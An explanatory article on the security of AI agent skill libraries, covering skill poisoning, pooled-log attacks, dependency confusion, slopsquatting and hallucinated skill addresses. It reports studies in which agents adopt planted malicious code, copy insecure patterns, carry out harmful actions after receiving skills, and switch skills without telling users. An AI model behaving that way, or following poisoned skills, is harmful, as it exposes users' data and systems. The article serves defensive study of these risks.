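# Security of the tool libraries that AI agents write and reuse: poisoning, delayed backdoors and provenance

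## How agents build skill libraries, and why a library is a supply chain

An AI agent is a language model that completes tasks in steps by running code or calling other software. By default, when a session ends, the agent loses whatever it worked out, such as a company's invoice format or how to use an awkward web service. The usual remedy is a skill library, a persistent store of skills, which are reusable units of code, written instructions or both. The agent retrieves skills when a new task resembles an old one, and in many systems it also adds its own. Researchers call an agent self-evolving when it improves by writing and revising its own skills while the underlying model stays the same.

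A skill is a procedure that an agent can reuse. It differs from a tool, such as a web search, which performs one fixed operation, from a plan, which serves only one task, and from a memory, which records what happened. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, formally defines a skill as $S = (C, \pi, T, R)$. Here $C$ is the condition under which the skill applies, $\pi$ is the procedure, $T$ is the test for whether it has finished, and $R$ is the interface (a name, parameters and a return value) through which an agent or another skill can call it. Because $\pi$ may call other skills, libraries tend to grow in layers.

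A skill's persistence matters for security. Unlike a wrong answer, which spoils one task, a harmful skill can spoil every later task that retrieves it and any skill built on it.

### One turn of the loop

The design goes back to *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays the building game Minecraft. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 to set gradually harder tasks and write a small program to solve each one. Each turn began with a search of the library. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, drafted a general suggestion for the task. The system combined this with feedback from the game and converted the result into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then fetched the five stored skills whose descriptions had the closest embeddings.

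With those five in its prompt, GPT-4 wrote a program and ran it in the game, and any error messages went back to GPT-4 for another attempt. A second instance of GPT-4, acting as critic, judged from the player's state whether the task was complete. If it was, the agent saved the program to the library, indexed by the embedding of a description that GPT-3.5 had written. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moved on to a different task.

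Voyager collected 63 distinct items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents that Wang and colleagues compared it with. The library helped mainly with the harder goals. Voyager made wooden and stone tools about equally fast with or without it, but made diamond tools only with the library, and then in one run out of three. AutoGPT, an unrelated agent, solved none of four unfamiliar tasks by itself, but with Voyager's library it solved three of them at least once in three tries. This result matters more for security because it shows that an agent can benefit from skills it did not write, which is why people started to share them.

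The same thing can happen outside a game. Suppose an accounts department asks its agent to clean a supplier spreadsheet with inconsistent date formats and duplicate invoices. The agent searches its library, finds nothing suitable, and writes a Python script that standardises the dates and removes the duplicates. It tests the script on a copy, sees that the totals agree, and saves it with a one-sentence description. A week later, someone in purchasing asks for two order lists to be merged. The description is close enough to this request that the agent retrieves the script, notices that it ignores currencies, and writes a second skill that calls the first. After a month, a dozen routine jobs may depend on a script that no person has read.

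Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EVOMAL*, a study of attacks on coding agents, put the loop into notation. For a task $x$ the agent retrieves the best-matching skills from its library $L$. When it has finished, it may write a new skill $s(x)$, and the library becomes

$$L \leftarrow L \cup \{s(x)\}.$$

From then on, $s(x)$ is a candidate for every retrieval. This step, which makes a new skill retrievable, is called admission. The formula doesn't include a review, so any checking has to come from a test that the designer places before admission. Voyager's critic checked whether the task was done, and the accounts agent compared totals. A script that cleaned the spreadsheet correctly but also sent a copy to an outsider would pass this kind of test.

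### Code skills and written instructions

Voyager's skills were pure code, but most skills now in circulation are folders built around a text file named SKILL.md. Anthropic introduced this format in October 2025 and opened it to other vendors that December. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee. The file has a short header followed by instructions in ordinary prose, such as to run a particular script if a form has fillable fields. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

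Agents load such a skill in stages to save room in the context window (the text a model can take in at once). At startup, the agent reads only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill. If a description seems to fit the user's request, the agent reads the whole SKILL.md, then opens other files as the work requires. The model chooses from the list of descriptions itself, so no embedding search is needed. The agent can also run bundled scripts without reading them. In Anthropic's example, a skill for PDF files, Claude runs a Python script that extracts form fields without loading the script's text. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent then sees a result without seeing the code that produced it.

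The prose in a SKILL.md file raises a problem that code does not, because instructions from the skill's author and any data the skill brings in reach the model as the same kind of text, as Li and colleagues observe. A database, by contrast, can keep a query separate from the values a user types into it, so that it doesn't treat a value as a command.

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only a name and a description in the header. Its examples include an author and a version number, but as entries in an optional, free-form metadata field. The format has no field for a hash or a signature, which would let a user check what a file is and who vouches for it. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), part of the Linux Foundation, took over the standard in October. The specification still had no version number at that point, according to KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026),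 a German trade report. Anthropic has proposed versioned releases and security guidance. By then, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), the format had a million published skills, nearly 280 million installations and support from more than 70 agent platforms.

### Skills distilled from experience

Models write skills poorly when they work from general knowledge alone. Jiang and colleagues cite SkillsBench, a benchmark on which skills curated by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills the agents generated for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. One response is to have agents write skills from experience records, the saved logs of past tasks. The result is usually an ordinary SKILL.md folder whose content is based on logs that may come from many people.

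*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), built by a team at Alibaba for the personal assistant agent OpenClaw and related agents, pools the logs of many users. Each user's agent uploads its complete sessions: the request, every action, the errors and replies that came back, and the final answer. A central service groups the sessions by the skill they used and puts those that used no skill in a separate group. Another agent, the evolver, then reads each group and refines the skill, creates a new one or makes no change. It reads successes and failures together, using the successes to decide which parts of a skill to keep and the failures to decide which parts to repair.

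At night the system runs the old and new versions of each candidate skill on relevant tasks from the day's sessions, and a model compares the outcomes. If the new version does better, every user's agent receives it the next morning. Ma and colleagues present it as an advantage that this happens "without manual curation".

Their trial simulated eight users over six days. Scores rose in all four task categories they reported; in search and retrieval, for example, they rose from 22.7 to 34.6 percent. For creative tasks, the nightly test accepted one new skill on the first night and rejected every later candidate. Ma and colleagues conclude that the shared pool "does not degrade over time", since only improvements get in. That conclusion holds only for performance on the tested tasks, and only as far as the judging model can assess it correctly. The comparison does not check whether a skill also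 does something harmful. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add in *When Experience Becomes Instruction* that SkillClaw's quality checks are optional and do not assess whether the people who supplied the sessions are trustworthy.

*Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026), also largely from Alibaba, works in one batch. It starts from an existing skill, or a weak draft of one, runs an agent with it on a set of tasks with known answers, and labels each log a success or failure. Separate copies of the model then study one log each. In successful logs, they look for habits worth keeping. When a log shows a failure, they may open the files involved, compare them with the right answer and try out a fix, and they drop the failure if they cannot explain it. The copies propose patches to the skill, which the system merges in groups of up to $B$. It then merges the results in the same way until one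 patch remains, which takes $\lceil \log_B |\mathcal{P}| \rceil$ rounds for $|\mathcal{P}|$ patches. The merging model is instructed to keep what recurs across patches and discard one-off edits.

Trace2Skill's main test was spreadsheet work. A Qwen model using Anthropic's own spreadsheet skill passed 48.3 percent of 200 held-out tasks, and 69.8 percent after Trace2Skill reworked the skill. Skills also transferred between models, and those distilled from a small model's logs often helped a larger one.

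SkillClaw and Trace2Skill both treat repetition as evidence. If the same lesson appears in ten logs, it probably reflects something real about the task. This inference is sound if the logs are independent, but much weaker if one person supplied several of them. In SkillClaw, ordinary users supply logs by using the product. Trace2Skill's logs come from the operator's own runs, which are harder for an attacker to reach, though Chen and colleagues name some routes: people who contribute to the task collection, tampered logging, or an outside environment whose responses end up in the log.

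### The vocabulary of the software supply chain

Software developers have used a similar arrangement for decades, and much of the vocabulary for skill libraries comes from them. A package is a bundle of code, with a name and a version number, that its author publishes for others to install. For example, openpyxl lets Python programs read and write Excel files, and the accounts agent's script might well use it. A dependency is a package that other software needs to run. If the script uses openpyxl, it depends on that package, which in turn depends on a smaller one called et_xmlfile. The installer fetches both, even though the user asked only for openpyxl.

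Registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, store and distribute packages. A maintainer is a person with the right to publish new versions under a package's name.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single character gives a different hash, so matching hashes show that two copies are the same. A publisher makes a signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. Neither is evidence that the file is harmless, because a publisher can hash and sign malware too.

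A program's supply chain is the packages it depends on, the people who maintain them, and the machines that build and deliver them. Attackers like to target it because one successful break-in reaches everyone who relies on the compromised part.

### From a package's path to a skill's path

A developer writes a package, often with colleagues who review changes, and a maintainer releases it to a registry. Another developer chooses it by name and adds it to a project. The installer brings in the dependencies, perhaps checking each against a recorded hash, and the program runs. New versions go through the same steps.

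A published skill follows nearly the same path as a software package. Li and colleagues divide that path into creation, distribution, deployment and execution. An author writes the skill's folder and uploads it to a marketplace, which serves as the registry. The big community marketplaces require no security review before publication, and attackers have already used them to spread malicious skills. A user then installs the skill. If it contains a script that needs openpyxl, the user also depends on that package's entire supply chain.

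Agents choose skills differently from how developers choose packages. A developer picks a package once, by its exact name, and the program uses that package until somebody edits the project. A person may decide which skills to install, but the agent chooses among them again for each task, based on the description that each skill's author wrote.

A software project can also record the hash of every dependency, so that the installer refuses any file that has changed. The skill format requires no comparable check on updates. Li and colleagues find that a user's approval is tied to the skill's identity, so it still applies if the author, or someone who has broken into the author's account, later changes the contents. Withdrawing a skill from the marketplace does not solve this, because copies remain on users' machines and in other repositories.

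### When the author is also the user

All of this assumes a publisher, which a self-evolving library can do without. The agent writes a skill, admits it and later uses it, without the skill passing through a marketplace, a maintainer's account or a release. Wu and colleagues call this "a second, unmediated admission path into the trusted library". Defences built for packages mostly check a publisher's name, scan an uploaded file or verify a signature, but a skill that the agent wrote itself has no publisher and no upload.

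In the self-evolving systems described here, the same model writes the skills and checks them, whereas a company's home-made script is usually seen by someone other than its author. GPT-4 both wrote and judged Voyager's programs. In SkillClaw's trial, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max did the users' tasks, revised the skills and validated the revisions. Trace2Skill's main experiments used the same model to produce the logs, analyse them and merge the patches. A model that misses a harmful step while writing a skill will quite possibly miss it again while checking.

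A bad skill that stays in one agent's private library endangers one user, while a bad package can endanger thousands. An operator could also hold every new skill until a person has approved it. SkillClaw gives up both protections because it sends accepted skills to everyone and deliberately omits human review. When Anthropic introduced the SKILL.md format, it likewise looked forward to agents that "create, edit, and evaluate Skills on their own".

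Authorship is also much less useful for deciding whether to trust a skill than whether to trust a package. Even if a defender knows that the agent wrote a skill, they still need to know which logs, web pages and older skills were in the agent's context at the time.

### Where harm can enter

Harm can enter at six points along the loop, and different people can reach each of them.

| Point | What can go wrong | Who could reach it |
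|---|---|---|
| Source material | Logs, documents or older skills that the agent learns from contain a harmful practice | Users of a pooled system; authors of the files, websites and task sets the agent works with; publishers of skills it reads |
| Writing | The agent turns that material into a harmful skill, or makes a dangerous mistake unaided | For a published skill, its author; for a self-written one, anyone who shaped the source material |
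| Admission | A harmful skill passes a test of usefulness, or meets no test | Marketplace publishers; contributors to a pooled system; the operator who sets the rules |
| Retrieval | The agent picks the wrong skill for a task | Anyone who can publish a skill with a name and description of their choosing |
| Update | A changed version replaces the one a user approved | The maintainer; whoever takes over the maintainer's account; in a pooled system, users whose sessions prompt a revision |
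| Execution | The skill misuses the agent's access to files, passwords and networks | Its author; whoever controls the packages or web addresses it fetches while running |

In most published research, the attacker has modest capabilities. Li and colleagues' attacker can publish skills under any identity, change them after people have installed them, register packages and take over accounts, but cannot alter the model. Chen and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who can read publicly available skills and contribute a limited share of the session logs, but cannot see other users' logs or the evolver's instructions. Wu and colleagues' attacker publishes a handful of skills before the agent starts work and knows nothing about its future tasks. The last two attackers need only an ordinary account on a marketplace or a pooled service.

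The six points do not always occur in the order shown in the table. SkillClaw tests its candidates overnight by running them with the full set of tools on users' idle machines. By the time the system rejects a candidate in the morning, it has already run on a user's machine.

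## Faults that arise without an attacker

A skill library can become unsafe without an attack. For example, an agent may write a careless script that passes a test of usefulness and that later tasks then rely on. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that drifts in an unintended direction and ends in harm. Researchers need to know how much damage occurs without an attacker before they can judge how much an attacker adds.

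### The misevolution experiments

Shao and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of tasks, each built around a different kind of security flaw. The first task in a pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive file into a folder, and the agent could save the code it wrote as a tool (called a code skill here). The second task was similar but riskier, such as unpacking an archive that might contain file names crafted to make the code write outside the folder. The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether the agent had handled the second task safely and, if not, what had gone wrong.

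On average across eight models, 65.5 percent of the second tasks ended unsafely. Rates ranged from 56 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76 percent for GPT-4o, so the "over 76%" in the paper's introduction is the worst model's result. In 34.5 percent of all cases, the stored tool had a flaw. In another 31 percent, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a check that the new situation required. Even a perfect scan of the stored tools would have missed these cases, which make up nearly half of the failures.

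These rates probably overstate the everyday risk, since the second task in every case was aimed at a known weakness. The agent's instructions also encouraged toolmaking, with the promise that "creating helpful tools will be rewarded". With 25 cases, a single case moves a model's score by four points. Human experts rechecked the judgments for two models, and their agreement with the judge was 0.72 and 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the judging seems reasonably sound. A bigger gap is that the main results give no rate for agents that did the second task without a stored tool, so they don't show whether fresh code would have been better than reuse.

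*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated the experiment in February 2026 with 11 newer models. Rates ranged from 24 percent for GPT-5.2 to 56 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, with a mean of about 43 percent. The paper reports a rate of zero before self-evolution, but the measure counts only cases in which the agent reuses a stored tool, so an agent without a library would always score zero.

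Both studies also tested whether agents recognise bad code from outside. Someone has to plant this code, but the agent then brings it into the library on its own initiative. Shao and colleagues created 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, then asked agents to package each one as a tool. Six models refused between 0.27 and 7.28 percent of the time. The instructions told them to rely mainly on the project's readme file, which probably contributed to the low refusal rates. When the researchers asked for a safety assessment first, Qwen3-235B's refusal rate rose from 7.28 to 69 percent.

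The 2026 models did only slightly better by default, adopting 82 to 95 percent of the malicious projects. A safety reminder cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate from 86 to 3 percent but left Seed-OSS-36B's at 89 percent. For tools the agents had written themselves, the same reminder made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stayed at 40 percent, so a model that can spot planted code when reminded may still miss faults in code it wrote itself.

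### A baseline for harm

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tested 21 combinations of agent and skill-writing method. Each combination built a library from a series of tasks, then used it on three harmless tasks in a new session. The agents did something harmful in 1.5 percent of the new tasks when all the earlier tasks had been harmless, and in 13.1 percent when half had been malicious.

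The 1.5 and 65.5 percent figures measure different things. Mao and colleagues counted harmful objectives that the agent completed, on tasks that an agent with no learned skills had handled safely. Shao and colleagues counted weaknesses, many of which would have no effect until the agent encountered a hostile file or user. A library can therefore have many flaws and cause little visible harm for a long time.

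The 1.5 percent average is not a firm number either. When Mao and colleagues looked more closely at two of the combinations, they reported 16 percent with no malicious tasks, which is hard to reconcile with that average. Any claim about an attack on a particular agent needs a baseline from that agent.

### A flaw written once and used many times

Suppose an agent writes a script for unpacking archives that doesn't check the file names inside them. The script works on the company's own archives, so the agent keeps it. Six months later, several other skills call it, including one that unpacks email attachments from strangers. The missing check is now much more dangerous because strangers can choose the file names, even though nobody has made another mistake.

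Agents can also spread the flaw by imitating existing code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same programming task in two versions of a project that differed only in whether similar existing code was secure. Across 20 pairs from five real C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower beside the insecure code. In a second setting, where agents wrote new web applications next to unrelated ones, the share was on average only 3.4 points lower with insecure neighbours than with none.

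Ignorance explains only part of this copying. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, they identified the flaw in 69.9 percent of cases. When asked why they had written it that way, they pointed to similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5 percent of cases. Telling the agents to be careful reduced the copying but did not stop it. The experiments used code repositories, not skill libraries, but a retrieved skill reaches the model in much the same way as a file it has just opened, so there is little reason to expect the copying to stop there.

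### A lesson carried into the wrong setting

Other skills are correct when written and become unsafe when the agent applies them elsewhere. In one of Shao and colleagues' hand-made cases, an agent wrote a tool to anonymize a customer database by removing names and phone numbers. It later used the tool on medical records before passing them to a commercial team. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which together can be enough to identify a patient.

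Comparing the tool's hash before and after would show no difference, because the code was the same. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) concludes that "preserving content alone does not preserve safe reuse", because safe reuse depends on whether the old information is still appropriate in its new role.

Saved experience can mislead an agent in the same way, even when it contains no code. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent that stored its past interactions and the ratings customers gave. It behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This single success led it to treat refunds as the way to please people, and by round 60 its safety had fallen sharply.

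In a larger test, using histories the researchers had written to mislead the models, seven models chose the historically popular action over the user's or company's real interest in 71.8 percent of cases on average. Telling the models to treat memories as reference material lowered this to 51.4 percent. These figures measure how easily such histories mislead the models, not how often they occur. An attacker can supply such a history deliberately, which makes this weakness useful for poisoning.

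### A skill that goes stale

A skill can also become insecure while its text and task stay the same. Suppose it installs a specific version of a package, and the package's maintainers later find a security hole and fix it in the next version. The skill keeps installing the vulnerable version. It still produces the right output, so neither the user nor the agent has any reason to check it again.

Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, list eight kinds of change that can do this:

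- a moved web address
- a new version number
- a changed configuration
- a migrated programming interface
- a deprecated feature
- a different data format
- a new login method
- an updated dependency

Package registries and changelogs provided 107 real examples of such changes. Most of these changes probably just break the skill, which is annoying but visible, while the ones that matter for security leave it running.

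Watching for every change produces too many alarms, because a changed version number matters in an install command but not in a comment. Fan and colleagues' monitor, SkillGuard, first has a model pick out the values that a skill depends on, then checks only those. It raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed, whereas simple checks without this step raised them in 40 percent. With the best model, it caught 76 percent of known changes. A single repair attempt succeeded 78 percent of the time when the repairing model was told which assumption had failed, compared with 10 percent when it was told only that the skill was out of date.

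SkillGuard finds broken assumptions, but it does not judge whether a skill was safe to begin with, and somebody has to keep running it. *SkillOps* (2026) calls the result of neglect "skill technical debt", meaning duplicates, missing checks and outdated code. These may not break any single skill, but they make the whole library less reliable.

### Why a passed test does not show safety

A test of usefulness can pass a script that also leaks data, as with the accounts agent's spreadsheet. It also covers only one situation. Let $x_0$ be the test input and $e_0$ the software environment on the day of the test. Passing shows that the output of skill $s$ was acceptable for that one pair. Safety is a much broader claim:

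$$\text{effects}(s, x, e) \subseteq \text{allowed}(x, e) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } e \text{ met in use.}$$

The left side covers everything the skill does, including the answer it returns. A hostile archive is a new $x$, and a changed package is a new $e$. When the agent moves from customer data to medical data, the set of allowed effects shrinks, so a tool that previously followed the rule can break it with the same code.

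Tests of this kind can miss even plain errors. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, saved 222 tools that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written during a series of tasks and tested each on new inputs for its intended job. Of these tools, 215 failed every test, while reference tools written by hand passed them all. Nothing had flagged the bad tools during the original sessions because the checker scored only the answers to tasks, not the tools.

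The study is a small pilot with one inexpensive model, and the agents completed only about a third of the graded tasks in those sessions. Many of the 215 tools therefore came from failed tasks, and a system that admitted skills only after a success would have kept fewer of them. The study still shows that an operator learns little about a library from the agent's success rate. Three of the five set-ups created tools and two created none, yet Kaliyev and Maryanskyy could not reliably tell the set-ups apart by tasks completed.

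### When many users depend on one component

Reused code can also become unavailable, even if it is well written. On 22 March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu removed all 273 of his packages from npm after the registry gave one of their names to the company behind the messaging app Kik. One of the packages, left-pad, was 11 lines of code that added characters to the start of a piece of text. Thousands of projects depended on it, many indirectly through popular tools such as Babel, and developers around the world could not build or install their software. npm restored the package about two hours later. It then barred authors from removing a package more than 24 hours old if another project depended on it.

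Left-pad caused trouble because many projects needed it and one person could withdraw it, although the package itself had no fault. A skill is somewhat better protected, since installing it normally copies the whole folder to the user's machine. But a skill that downloads a package or calls a web service each time it runs is just as exposed as those projects were. An agent may also respond to a missing package by trying another name, possibly one the model has invented.

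### When reuse makes agents safer

Programmers usually regard reuse as good for security. Jiang and colleagues argue that the same is true of skills. A curated skill that has worked well in several contexts should be better than an improvised plan, just as a tested library function is better than code written on the spot.

Reuse by itself does not raise the average number of flawed uses. Suppose that a newly written tool has a certain flaw with probability $p$, and that $n$ tasks need such a tool. Writing a new tool for each task gives $np$ flawed uses on average. Writing one and reusing it gives the same average, but either all the uses are flawed or none are. Reuse does help if an attacker needs only one flawed use. With $p = 1/3$ and ten tasks, the chance that at least one of ten independent tools has the flaw is $1 - (2/3)^{10}$, or 98 percent, compared with 33 percent for a single shared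 tool. The real difference is smaller, because the same model tends to repeat its mistakes.

The larger benefit is that one review covers every use. If it lowers the chance that a tool is flawed from $p$ to $q$, then over $n$ uses the expected number of flawed ones falls from $np$ to $nq$. Unlike an unreviewed library, a reviewed one also lets a later repair reach everyone who shares the tool.

Automated review can provide part of this benefit. In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026), agents wrote tools for detecting dangerous behaviour and often introduced security flaws, even when instructed not to. A separate auditing agent then checked each tool for ten types of flaw, tried to repair what it found, and rejected tools that still failed. This generally cut the rate of vulnerable tools by more than half. Good examples can also help. Sun and colleagues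 found that new code was safer with secure neighbouring applications than with none.

Even a carefully reviewed skill is safe only for the uses its reviewer had in mind. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave five models harmless skills. Accuracy on harmless tasks rose by an average of 10.3 percentage points, but unsafe actions in response to harmful requests also rose by 10.3 points. Skills written by experts increased unsafe actions by 12.7 points. In one example, an agent refused to microwave a phone, but after receiving general instructions for household tasks, it recognised the danger and microwaved the phone anyway.

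Nothing in those instructions was wrong, so a reviewer would have had no reason to reject them. Checking each action just before the agent carried it out worked better. This check could use the actual request, which the reviewer did not have, and it lowered the rate of unsafe actions by 23.8 to 46.2 points, depending on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues found that the skills still improved accuracy with the check in place.

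## Fetching the wrong component: names, descriptions and dependency confusion

Reviewing a component only helps if that component is the one that runs. An installer selects a file based on a package's name, and an agent selects a skill based on its task. Either can select the wrong one, and an attacker can exploit this without altering the reviewed component.

### How an installer finds a package

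When a script needs the openpyxl package, the installer looks up which versions a registry lists under that name. It then downloads one that meets the script's requirements, usually the newest. Some packages also run their own code during installation. SLSA (2024), a project that publishes a security framework for software supply chains, points out that many package managers identify a package by its name alone.

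A single registry can make sure that each name has one owner. That guarantee disappears when the installer consults two registries, as it often does in companies that keep their own packages in a private registry and take the rest from a public one. Willison (2021), in *10th February 2021*, highlighted an option in pip, Python's standard installer, that makes it search both and install the highest version number it finds. If $V_r(n)$ is the set of versions that registry $r$ offers under the name $n$, and $R$ is the set of registries consulted, pip chooses

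$$v^* = \max \bigcup_{r \in R} V_r(n).$$

This formula doesn't include the publisher. Suppose a company's private registry holds version 1.4 of a package called acme-invoices, and a stranger publishes version 9.0 of a package with the same name on the public registry. The installer takes the stranger's package, a failure known as dependency confusion.

### Birsan's test of 35 companies

The security researcher Alex Birsan made the problem widely known in February 2021. In 2020, another researcher, Justin Gardner, had shown him a list of dependencies from software that PayPal used internally. Some of the names did not exist on the public npm registry, and Birsan wondered which package an installer would choose if public packages had the same names.

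He collected similar names from files that companies had exposed on GitHub and elsewhere, then published packages under those names on npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. He used his real account and labelled the packages as security research. Each package reported which machine had installed it.

Machines at more than 35 companies did so, including Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Tesla, according to a BleepingComputer report carried by Node Weekly. Nobody at these companies had to mistype a name or approve anything. Birsan said that every company had permitted such tests, through a public bug bounty programme or a private agreement, and he earned more than $130,000 in rewards. The figure shows that the fault was common among large companies, but not how common, because it leaves out the companies where the test failed.

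Yelp fixed its own systems within a day, but no patch could fix everyone's. NVD's *CVE-2021-24105 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the standard installers for Python, .NET, Java and JavaScript among those affected. Microsoft, which wrote the entry, concluded that only "reconfiguring installation tools and workflows" could solve the problem, so each organisation had to find and repair its own settings. Imitators appeared within 48 hours and put more than 5,000 packages on npm and PyPI in less than a month, according to PortSwigger's *Tactic gathers pace as malicious packages proliferate*.

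Dustin Ingram, a director of the Python Software Foundation, disapproved of the test. He spent an hour removing some of Birsan's packages from PyPI, and argued that there were better ways to protect the whole ecosystem, not just the companies that pay bounties.

### The PyTorch incident

Nearly two years later, somebody used dependency confusion against PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, by uploading a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI. PyTorch's experimental "nightly" builds depended on a genuine package of that name, and the project distributed both through its own registry. Because pip gave PyPI precedence, people who installed a nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December 2022 received the malicious package, according to the notice that PyTorch (2022) published on 31 December. The stable releases were unaffected.

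The substitute collected system details and files, including files from the folder where developers usually keep their login keys, and sent them to an outside server. It did this only when a program imported the triton component, which PyTorch did not do by default, so some people who installed it probably lost nothing. Wiz (2022), a cloud security company, reports that the package's creator later denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. Victims could not verify the deletion, so they had to treat their keys as stolen.

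PyTorch learned of the package on 30 December. It withdrew the affected builds, renamed the dependency to pytorch-triton and registered a placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

### Names that people mistype and models invent

In typosquatting, an attacker registers a name one or two characters away from a popular package's name and waits for someone to make that typo. Language models make a different mistake by recommending plausible packages that do not exist. If an attacker registers one of these names, anyone who follows the model's advice installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

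In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent packages, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2 percent of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open-source models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. Their rates ranged from 3.6 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one with downloadable weights, had a rate of 4.8 percent. Models from 2025 and 2026 therefore invent packages about as often as the better models of 2024 did.

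The models in these tests answered without looking anything up, so an agent that can search a registry may do better. But the prompts have been public since January 2025, and newer models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates look too low. The rate also depends on the type of request. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested models that run on a user's own computer and found invented names in 0 to 10 percent of routine coding tasks, but in 40 to 73 percent of cases when the prompts were designed to provoke them.

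Different models often invent the same name. The five models Churilov tested had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach customers of several AI companies. Few people seem to have tried this so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were on a registry about six months later, and at least one of these had carried malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

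### One invented name, requested again and again

The low registration rate is less reassuring for a skill library. If a model invents a package name in a one-off answer, the installation usually fails and the agent tries something else. Harm is possible only if somebody has already registered the name. A stored skill requests the package every time an agent reuses it, so an attacker can register the name at any point in the skill's life. An unchanged skill that used to fail harmlessly could then install malware. In Churilov's main group of unpublished names, the median time to registration was 89 days among the names that somebody registered.

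One such name has already spread through public skills. In October 2025 a developer added 47 model-written skills to a public repository, and at least two of them included an instruction for agents to run react-codeshift, a package that did not exist. The model had apparently combined the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. By January 2026 the instruction had reached 237 repositories, mostly through direct copying and once through a Japanese translation.

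Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, then registered the name and published an empty package. After the usual first-day burst of downloads by automated scanners, the package still got one to four downloads a day. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen attributes these to agents following the skills. Download counts cannot prove this, but an empty, unpublicized package has few other likely users.

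An admission test that ran every install command would have caught react-codeshift before January, because the installation would have failed, but the package would pass today. Checking that a package exists stops working once somebody registers the name, which is when the danger starts. Raj and Sahu's detector adds a classifier that looks for suspicious features in the package's name and registry record. Eriksen recommends confirming that the publisher is the expected one.

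Agents can also fetch the wrong skill. When a user asks for a popular skill by name, the agent may have to guess its full address, including the owner. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, found that models invented a non-existent skill in up to 100 percent of installation requests, depending on the skill and the model. They registered some of the invented addresses and tested three assistant agents, which fetched the planted skill in at least eight of ten attempts in every set-up. They had chosen addresses they knew the models tended to invent, so these results are worst cases, not typical rates.

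Even if an address is correct, someone else can later gain control of it. *SkillSeek* (2026) cites a finding by Holzbauer and colleagues that 121 marketplace skills pointed to abandoned repositories that a stranger could claim.

### Two skills with the same name or the same job

Once skills are on a user's machine, their names can still collide. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* notes that skill names lack namespaces, which are prefixes that tie a name to one publisher. Anyone can also label a skill "official", and only some marketplaces check the claim.

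Coding agents differ in how they handle a project skill and a user's personal skill that share a name. *One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code uses the personal skill, Gemini CLI and the Copilot CLI use the project's, and Codex lists both. Safety rules that a team puts in a project skill may therefore apply in one product but not in another.

Yan and colleagues also studied skills that do the same job under different names. They estimated from 20,947 public repositories that nearly one in four installed skills had an equivalent in the same installation. They also tested 312 pairs of equivalent skills in Claude Code, first with one skill installed and then with both. Adding the second skill reduced use of the first by 19.9 percentage points, while adding an unrelated skill reduced it by 5.9 points.

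The agents completed as many tasks as before, so a test of usefulness would not have detected a problem. However, compliance with requirements that only the original skill contained fell by 5.6 points. In one run, the original skill required the agent to save a note without committing anything to the project's version history, but with the rival installed, the agent committed the work. Users had little chance of noticing such changes. Across the 113 runs where the rival replaced the original, the agent's final reply named the skill only 0.9 percent of the time and never mentioned that there had been a choice.

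None of these skills was malicious, so the study gives a baseline for how often an agent picks an unintended skill when nobody is trying to influence it.

### Descriptions written to win

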